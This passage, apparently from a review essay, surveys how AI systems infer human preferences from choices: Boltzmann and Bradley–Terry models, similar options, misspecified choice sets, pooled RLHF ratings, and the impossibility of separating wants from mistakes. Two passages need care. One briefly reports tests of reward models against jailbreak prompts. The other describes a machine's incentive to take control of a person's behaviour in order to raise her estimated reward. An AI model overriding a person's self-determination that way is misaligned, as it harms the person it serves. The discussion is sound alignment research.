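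If the difference in utility between videos and sleep were ten times as large, the model predicts that her odds of watching videos would rise from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 billion to 1, and she would go to bed early roughly once in ten million years. People do take more care over important choices, but not that much more. Grether and Plott found that real money did not reduce preference reversals. In these reversals, people overpriced the long shot much more often than the safe bet, which independent random errors would not explain.

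A less strict test drops the exact formula and assumes only fixed utilities plus independent noise of the same kind for every option. Under that assumption, a person who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 75% of the time must pick A over C at least 90% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this test to language models' choices and found significant violations for every model and dataset tested. These were not human choices, though developers do use language models to judge other models' answers. For people, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some participants' choices between gambles formed cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and later researchers have disputed how common this is.

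### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists usually explain the problem of similar options with buses. A commuter can drive or take a red bus, likes both equally, and so takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. All three options have the same utility, so the formula gives each a probability of one third, and the predicted chance of driving falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible forecast would leave it at 50% and split the rest between the buses.

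The error comes from an assumption in McFadden's derivation that each bus's utility includes its own independent random amount. Two buses therefore have two chances of being unusually attractive that morning. But whatever makes a person want to take the bus that day, such as a sore foot, applies equally to both colours.

The same flaw can reverse an observer's conclusion about what someone prefers. If "watch a video" counts as one option, the woman's record implies that she prefers videos to sleep. Suppose she behaves the same way, but the observer lists each of her app's 100 equally good videos as a separate option. She watches any particular video on 0.9% of nights and goes to sleep on 10%, so the model now ranks sleep above every video, with a product of about 2.4.

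Bobu and colleagues met this problem in robotics, where a person guiding a robot arm can choose from a continuous range of movements and nearly every movement has close neighbours. Their repair, called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), builds on earlier work by Faruk Gul and co-authors. It divides the weight of each option by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

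$$P(c) \propto \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c'} s(c, c')}$$

The similarity *s* is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The car resembles only itself, so its weight stays at 1. Each bus also resembles the other, so each has a weight of one half. The probabilities are therefore 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

To test whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 online participants to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Some saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. Others saw the same left-hand path with three similar paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model had predicted 23% and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

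This result is fairly clear evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but weaker evidence for LESS. The second group had only 37 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of the extra paths. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people show a robot arm how to carry a mug. A robot can't consider every possible movement, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the robot learned from a single demonstration and a small sample, its conclusions depended less on which alternatives were sampled under LESS than under the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks. When it learned from all 12 people together, its conclusions depended more on the sample under LESS.

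To use LESS, someone must also specify which features make two options similar. Most commuters ignore the colour of a bus, but a child might wait half an hour for the red one. Sen's example of the dinner guest shows the same difficulty for revealed preference.

### Options the chooser never considered

The formula divides by a sum over the available options, so an observer who has the wrong list of options will infer the wrong preference. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller pack that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

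Cundy and Filan give a similar case. Someone crossing a city considers walking or taking a taxi but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An algorithm that includes the bicycle among the options may infer that the person enjoys sitting in taxis.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how much that person minds crossing lava and taking a long time. They gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes and measured regret, the reward the robot loses by not knowing the person's real options. The median regret was zero for each of five kinds of mismatch, because the robot usually chose an equally good route anyway. The mean was 2.06 for one kind, but only 0.23 for the kind that includes the peanut example, where the robot's list contains everything on the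 person's list and something better.

The high average came from a few very bad results among 24 trials. In these, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot's list of options left out the even worse routes she had rejected and included several better ones that were closed to her. Her choice was the worst route on that list, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys, when she actually disliked both.

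Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list of options, since the robot is then less likely to overlook what the person rejected. This would make complete reversals rarer, but it wouldn't help in the shopper's case, where the robot's list is already too long. The simulations also drew most of the lists at random, whereas real people overlook options for particular reasons, and a shop may choose its packaging with those reasons in mind.

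Raters in RLHF are in a better position because they can see both answers on the screen. The problem with training a reward model on their choices is instead that the choices come from many people.

### Many raters, one score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would prefer to read something else.

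Suppose that 80% of users are in this majority and that seeing the information lowers each one's utility by 1 unit, while it raises the utility of each of the other 20% by 10. Showing it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if everyone votes for the option they prefer, 80% of the votes go against showing it, and a Bradley–Terry model will score the information about 1.4 lower than the alternative. The model was designed to treat odds of 4 to 1 as one person's moderately strong preference. Here the odds reflect only how many users prefer each option, so the score leaves out how strongly they prefer it.

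Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, a Bradley–Terry model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%, so the model ranks B first. If developers had left C out of the comparisons, the model would have ranked A first. A rater who understands the rule can also exploit it by marking down a strong rival to their favourite answer.

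If the hidden influences scatter people's utilities in the same way for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, no method is guaranteed to recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Gölz and colleagues study how much average utility can be lost when RLHF pools comparisons from different users. They assume that each user follows the Boltzmann model, with the same β and with utilities between 0 and 1. RLHF fits a single reward model to the pooled comparisons, as if one "mythical user" had made them all. In the worst case, the best available policy gives users at least about β times as much utility on average as the policy RLHF finds. If the trained model must also stay close to the original language model, as developers normally require, this ratio can grow exponentially with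 β.

More reliable users make the worst case worse because errors carry the only information about how strong a preference is. A perfectly reliable user who slightly prefers an answer gives the same verdict as one who badly needs it. These worst cases don't show how much ordinary users lose.

Hidden context can also come from the developers. Anthropic published a dataset in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. But the second model was no use for judging which of two ordinary answers was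 more helpful, so developers can't simply discard the helpfulness judgements.

Their repair gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where the judgements conflict. With this change alone, the new models preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the standard model did. Results improved when they judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The better of their two versions then preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, and its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. This caution suits jailbreaks because the objection to harm should outweigh the other judgements. It could backfire for the Pell Grant information, which helps some users greatly and mildly annoys the rest, because judging answers only by their worst scores ignores the large benefit.

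### Replacing Bradley–Terry

Much of the recent work on alternatives deals with cycles, which neither single scores nor a utility function can fit. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each answer is an arrow on a flat surface, and whether one beats another depends on the angle between them. Three arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, can form a cycle in which each beats the next. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which one of the two coordinates is the same for every answer.

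On test data built to contain cycles, this model was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry models did no better than guessing. The mathematics more or less guarantees that result. Zhang and colleagues also report consistent gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Those gains are more informative, although a more flexible model might do better there for reasons unrelated to cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops the approach by separating the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking from the part that forms cycles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for preference learning that hold even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

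Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model that reproduces this cycle describes the group correctly, but it doesn't determine which answer an assistant should give.

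Nash learning from human feedback deals with that by looking for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. In this example, that policy would give each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues find that the method also limits the harm from pooling. In the worst case, the best policy delivers about β/2 times as much average utility as the one developers get, or about two and a half times as much when β is 5. This limit holds with or without the requirement to stay close to the original model, and no method can guarantee a better one when each user supplies only one comparison.

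Other researchers have changed what the reward model learns from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if most of the winning answers in a dataset are detailed and polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. It proposes using feedback that people write in their own words. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a language model to write out its reasoning before it judges an answer, but keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood for fitting the final judgements.

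Unlike a verdict alone, written feedback can show whether a rater chose an answer because it was correct or because they liked its confident tone. If it was the tone, the developer still has to decide whether to treat that as something the rater wants or as a mistake to correct.

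## Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what that person wants without assuming something that behaviour does not supply. If they are right, a developer could not tell a rater's tastes from the rater's errors just by watching for longer.

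### One record, two unknowns

Their argument starts by splitting a person in two. One part is her reward function *R*, which represents what she wants. The other is her planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits, oversights and biases. Her policy π is what comes out when the planner is applied to the reward function:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The observer knows the policy π and has to find both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. This is like having to identify two numbers when told only that their product is 12. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the planner is a perfect maximiser or a Boltzmann chooser, then solving for *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens when nobody knows the planner.

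Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. With such a planner, the woman with the videos might want to sleep, watch videos or learn Portuguese, and she would still watch on nine nights out of ten.

This matters for a machine that has to act on her behalf. Whatever the machine does, she might have a reward function on which its regret, the reward it loses by not knowing what she wants, is at least half the worst regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. The proof takes the reward function with the widest gap, *D*, between its best and worst policies, and pairs it with its negative. If the machine's policy falls short of the best by some amount on one function, it falls short by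 the rest of *D* on the other. The two shortfalls add up to *D*, so at least one is *D*/2 or more. A machine that tossed a coin each night to decide whether to turn off her screen would lose, on average, half of what was at stake whether she wanted videos or sleep, and no other policy could guarantee a smaller loss.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

A planner that ignores everything a person wants is an implausible explanation of their behaviour, even if it fits. Scientists often have to choose among explanations that fit the same data, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and they usually prefer the simplest. An observer might likewise look for the planner and reward function that are simplest as a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

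They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward function is | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and watches by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
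| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and always does the worst thing |

(The proof assumes that a policy picks one definite action in each situation, so her tenth night has to count as a different situation from the other nine.)

Each of the three explanations is at most a few lines longer than the shortest one that fits her behaviour. Given a program for any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour, we can get her policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. We can also turn a program for the policy into any of the three explanations by adding a few lines. The first needs only an instruction to ignore the input and a reward function that is always zero. The second needs a reward function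 that gives 1 to the action the policy picks, and a planner that loops through the actions to find the one with the highest reward.

The second explanation is revealed preference taken literally. It treats her as perfectly rational by assuming that whatever she does is what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also found a more troubling rival, because it starts from a sensible explanation and turns it upside down. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats a reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

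$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Reversing both a person's wants and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. In the Boltzmann model, for example, the predicted choice between videos and sleep depends only on β times the difference in their utility. If a woman prefers videos by 1 and β is 2.2, she usually does what she prefers and watches on 90% of nights. The model also predicts 90% if she prefers sleep by 1 and β is −2.2, because the product is the same, but now she usually does the opposite of what she prefers. If a new series raises her rate to 99%, she likes it more than the old one under the first explanation and less under the second.

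Asking her what she wants would not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. If her planner makes her act against her wants, it could also make her misreport them.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered several other measures of simplicity that might make the method work. Counting a program's running time as well as its length changes little, since the absurd explanations can be made to run about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone fails because the first explanation has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting the planner alone fails because the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three, but it still allows an explanation that uses the first in half of all situations and the second in the rest. They remark that most such suggestions they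 had heard came from a wish to escape the result, not from any principle about planners and rewards.

### What they proved and what they conjectured

The result that any reward function fits any behaviour is a plain theorem. The results about simplicity are also theorems, but only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which basic steps such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number take little code. Someone could design an unreasonable language in which the correct explanation of the woman is the single character 0 and every other explanation needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their general statements as semi-formal because nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language. The gap is modest, since flipping a sign takes little code in any language that programmers use.

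"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also conjectures that the explanation most people would accept, with plausible wants and recognisable biases, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason is that a full account of a bias has to include many details. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of rationality also vary in ways that their behaviour does not determine. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles on which many people depart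 from expected utility. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from errors and have not agreed on one.

None of this proves the conjecture, but the problem does not depend entirely on it. If the conjecture is true, an observer who favours simple explanations will prefer an absurd one to the sensible one. It could be false, for instance if the brain really has one part for wants and another for planning, so that the sensible explanation is also the shortest description of what a person does. Even then, the theorems show that the absurd explanations, and the mirror image of the sensible one, are at most a few lines longer.

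A difference of a few lines of code can still matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a ten-bit difference favours the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. But which explanation needs the extra bits depends on the programming language, and the choice of language is not evidence about the woman.

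### The assumptions people bring

People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. A friend who heard about the nine nights and the remarks each morning would probably say that the woman wants to sleep and lacks self-control. The impossibility result applies to the friend as much as to a computer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

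Taking β to be positive is a normative assumption. It means that people tend towards what is better by their own standards, which rules out the mirror-image woman. Few people would dispute this as a general rule, but it leaves open how far a person falls short of her own standards, and in which situations. The full Boltzmann model answers those questions, but only by assuming that all her errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann think that noisy rationality assumes too much and simplicity too little, and they hope that researchers can find a small set of assumptions in between from which the rest would follow with enough data. Resource rationality, which explains apparent errors as a sensible use of limited mental effort, is one candidate.

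Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She can fold, or call and let the better hand win the money, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer could look for evidence beyond her behaviour to tell which one she has.

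If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But we would have to assume that labels in the program, such as "chance of winning", mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no labels. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That would probably convince us, but only because we would be assuming that people who call when they know they will win want to win.

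The same problem arises when someone changes a person's behaviour deliberately. Suppose the video app starts playing each episode automatically, and the woman now watches on ten nights out of ten. She may want videos more than she did, or the app may have overridden wants that haven't changed. Both accounts fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine serving her estimated reward function has an incentive to override her, because it can raise her reward by taking control of her behaviour if she falls short of the best policy by her own standards. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet account for mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would object to losing.

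### What stays unknown when the model is right

Suppose the assumptions hold, and the woman really is a Boltzmann chooser with a known, positive β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly what an observer still cannot learn about her reward function when choices unfold over time and later rewards count for less. A discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 9 tonight.

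Two kinds of change to the reward function leave her behaviour exactly as it was. The first works like a loan. Suppose watching videos brings an additional reward of 9 tonight and an additional −10 tomorrow. To someone with a discount rate of 0.9 these cancel, so she behaves the same with the loan as without it, and the same again if the loan is a hundred times larger. The general form, which researchers call potential shaping, adds a loan of any size Φ to every state *s*. A person receives the discounted amount on entering a state and repays the full amount on leaving it:

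$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s′* is the state that action *a* leads to. The second kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action. If an episode is equally likely to be gripping or dull, and she can't tell which when she presses play, a reward of 4 for a gripping episode and 0 for a dull one averages 2. So does 0 for gripping and 4 for dull, which might suit someone who watches to fall asleep. If going straight to bed is worth 1, she will prefer to watch by the same margin in both cases.

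Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann chooser, these are the only changes to the reward function that leave behaviour unaffected. They see this as good news because neither kind of change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched her. A machine that used the wrong one of these reward functions would still make the right decisions for her, as long as nothing else changed.

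The guarantee no longer holds if something changes. Suppose the app improves its recommendations, so that 90% of episodes are now gripping. Watching is then worth 3.6 on average to the woman who likes gripping episodes and 0.4 to the woman who likes dull ones, who should now go to bed. Someone who had observed either woman before the change could not have told which one she was. This is a problem because researchers often want a reward function they can use in new situations, not just a copy of someone's behaviour.

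A perfect maximiser's choices reveal even less. If she watches videos every night, we can infer that she likes them best, but not whether she would rather read or sleep when the internet is down. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes optimal behaviour can recover the best policies but generally not the ranking of the others, except when there is only one state and two actions.

Watching someone in several environments can reduce these uncertainties, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If we see what the woman does before and after the recommendations improve, we learn whether she likes gripping episodes, but no set of environments lets us distinguish her from her mirror image.

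### How wrong the model can be

No one's choices fit the Boltzmann model exactly, so in practice it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Skalse and Abate published two answers, a year apart, that at first seem to conflict.

In the earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that the Boltzmann model still works under many departures from its assumptions, at least if we only need the best policy. As long as a person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one, her choices need not follow the exponential formula. Suppose videos are best for her, followed by a book and then sleep, and she chooses videos on 80% of nights, a book on 5% and sleep on 15%. The Boltzmann model will correctly rank videos first.

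But it will put sleep above the book, which is wrong. Skalse and Abate show that if we need the whole ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong value for β. This error is harmless because it only rescales the inferred differences in utility, without changing their order. The result requires the true and assumed β to be positive, and the true β to be the same in every situation, so it does not cover someone who is careful at work and careless at bedtime. The model of perfect rationality tolerates no errors by either standard.

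The more lenient result is also less useful than it sounds for separating wants from mistakes, because it covers only departures in which the person still does what is best for her more often than anything else. If the woman is right each morning that sleep would have been better, her most frequent choice is a mistake, and the result does not apply to her.

A yes-or-no standard treats a trivial error in the ranking of policies like a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of an error as a distance between reward functions. They remove whatever makes no difference to how each function ranks policies, rescale what is left to a standard length, and measure how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them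 in exactly the opposite order.

| What the observer needs to get right | Departures from the Boltzmann model that do no harm |
|---|---|
| Which policies are best | Any pattern of choice in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely |
| The full ranking of policies | A wrong value of β, provided it is positive |
| The ranking, to within a small distance | Choices that a Boltzmann chooser with a slightly different reward function would make |

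The last row excludes some very small departures, including slight changes in behaviour, even though it looks permissive. If a model's predictions vary smoothly with the reward function, as the Boltzmann model's do, two reward functions that are almost exact opposites can predict almost identical behaviour. For example, with β at 1, someone who prefers videos by 0.001 watches on 50.025% of nights, and someone who prefers sleep by 0.001 watches on 49.975%. Their reward functions are 1 apart, the maximum distance, yet a tiny disturbance in the data would make an observer confuse them.

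Confusing two people who appear to hardly care can do as much harm as any other confusion, because the first person's record would also fit someone who prefers videos by a full unit but chooses very erratically, with β at 0.001.

The other small departure is a slightly wrong discount rate, which researchers can hardly avoid because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong rate can lead to the wrong best policy and the wrong ranking. They presumed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct results, but left the question for later work. That work showed that, however close the assumed rate is to the true rate, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward function, as long as the person's actions have some effect on what happens next.

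An observer who believes that the discount factor γ is 0.9 cannot rule out a reward function that includes a kind of loan, in which watching brings an extra 900 tonight and −1,000 tomorrow, because at that rate the two cancel. If γ is really 0.91, tomorrow's loss is worth 910 tonight, so the loan makes watching worse by 10, which could easily outweigh everything else in the reward function. With a larger loan, a smaller error in γ could have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes.

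The theorem shows that the data don't exclude such a reward function, but it gives no reason to think an algorithm would choose it. Most people would immediately reject a loan of 1,000, and so would an algorithm that favoured small or simple rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid their negative results. That would require the true reward function to be among the remaining candidates, which behaviour cannot show.

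### When better models do give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They asked whether improving a model of human behaviour reliably improves the reward function that researchers infer with it. If it does not, they point out, the whole approach is in doubt, because no model of people will ever be perfect.

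When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, it is always possible to construct behaviour that differs from the assumed model by as little as you like, yet makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. For example, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether she likes low or high numbers. The observer assumes that she is a Boltzmann chooser. In fact, if her parameter is below 0.001, meaning she likes low numbers, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from one tiny interval that contains the only observed choice. If that choice was 0.9, it is overwhelming evidence that she likes low numbers, but the observer infers that she likes high ones. When the interval is narrow enough, her true behaviour barely differs from the assumed model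 overall.

Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to worry about, since it needs a bias that strikes at exactly the recorded action. They then prove a reassuring result under two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, means roughly that a person responds steadily to changes in reward. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never push her towards vanilla. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then, on average over possible datasets,

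$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{divergence between true and assumed behaviour})$$

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant *c* is larger when she responds more strongly to reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

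Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate. This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the first assumption is that only one reward function fits the data best. Under that assumption, the observer has already excluded the loans, so nothing magnifies a small error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails. Their guarantee can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the formula limits the divergence to 500, which rules out practically nothing.

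Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that reward inference can work. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The researchers also used a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which the observer had to infer where the landing pad was from how a simulated pilot flew. These pilots misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour came with small errors in the inferred reward.

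Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. They trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of the imitation into a model of a near-perfect pilot, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

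The improvement is unsurprising, because each step added some of the correct answer to the model. Researchers who study people do not usually have the correct answer to add, and a model that is better on average may be worse in the situations that matter. Each task also had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad. This leaves no room for a loan and makes the tasks far easier than finding out what someone wants from her evenings.

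### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of bias on the same tasks. They used simulated subjects, partly because experimenters cannot choose which biases real people have, and partly because experimenters could not check the results against real people's reward functions. Chan and colleagues point out that inferring those functions from what people did or said would require already knowing which biases were at work.

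Each simulated bias changed one part of the calculation that a perfect planner would make. An optimist gave too much probability to good outcomes. Someone with an illusion of control misjudged how far her actions determined what happened next. Other simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, discounted the near future too steeply, cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, or felt losses more keenly than gains. A Boltzmann chooser made random errors. In 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions, an observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each of 64 reward functions.

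Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer that treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely scores about 4.16, so any higher score means that watching the behaviour made the observer's estimate worse.

When the observer knew the exact bias, it could often infer what biased people wanted more easily than what perfectly rational people wanted. Every bias except the one about gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a rational person. This comparison favours the biases, since Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each one afterwards, and many other settings made inference worse. But the effect makes sense, because a perfect chooser acts the same way under many different reward functions, while someone who errs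 in a known way may act differently under each. They prove that an observer can fully recover the reward function from Boltzmann choices in cases where perfect choices give no information about it.

In one driving simulation, for example, the driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she valued speed, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her reward function. One who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if she valued speed enough.

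| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With four equally likely reward functions, an observer who knows nothing scores about 1.386, so watching the most far-sighted driver taught the observer almost nothing. The other two scores are close to what we would expect if the drivers' behaviour split the four reward functions into two groups of two in the first case, and into a group of three and a group of one in the second. Watching the short-sighted drivers therefore gave the observer some information about their reward functions, though these were still hard to infer.

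Inference became much less accurate when the observer assumed Boltzmann choice and the person had some other bias. It was sometimes so bad that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. For example, suppose a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the distance she plans for. The Boltzmann observer assumes that she has taken both into account, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. If she does it again, the observer becomes more confident in this conclusion.

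Chan and colleagues also tested observers who were only partly right about a person's bias. Many who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did observers who knew the person was short-sighted but were wrong about the form, for example assuming a steep discount rate when she actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

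These findings fit with those of Hong and colleagues. A roughly correct model can be good enough when there are few candidate reward functions, but a model of the wrong kind can be worse than none. Chan and colleagues, however, told the partly informed observers what kind of bias to expect. An observer who assumes that the woman is short-sighted will read her nine nights as evidence of how strongly the next episode tempts her, rather than as evidence that she cares little about sleep. But somebody first has to decide that she is short-sighted, and her behaviour alone can't settle that, because her mirror image watches just as often.

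## Models that describe human error more closely

Once someone has decided that the woman with the videos is short-sighted, an observer can build short-sightedness into the planner and infer her reward function much as before. Some researchers write known biases into the planner. Others train a computer to learn them, or derive people's mistakes from the limited time and effort they have for thinking. Others examine what people are reporting when they compare two options.

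### Writing a known bias into the planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* sets the strength of the bias. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, a person values a reward at half its amount when it is one day away and a third when it is two days away. They would take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30.

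Suppose watching videos is worth 5 to the woman tonight and costs her 8 in tiredness tomorrow, while going straight to sleep is worth 0. At bedtime she counts only half of the tiredness:

$$5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 = +1$$

With β at 2.2, the Boltzmann formula then predicts that she watches on 90% of nights, which matches her record. But without discounting, the net value of watching is 5 − 8 = −3, so on this account her morning remarks are right. With the same β and no bias, she would watch on about one night in 740.

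Her record alone doesn't support this account over a simpler one. In the simpler account, tiredness counts for only −4 and she has no bias, so the balance is again +1 and she again watches on 90% of nights. The two accounts predict different behaviour when she chooses a day ahead, for example by setting a lock on the app. The biased woman then divides the pleasure by 2 and the tiredness by 3, for a balance of about −0.17, and chooses sleep 59% of the time. The unbiased woman still chooses videos 90% of the time. An observer who had narrowed the possibilities to these two accounts could use such choices to tell them apart, but treating the −3 as what she really wants would still require a value judgement.

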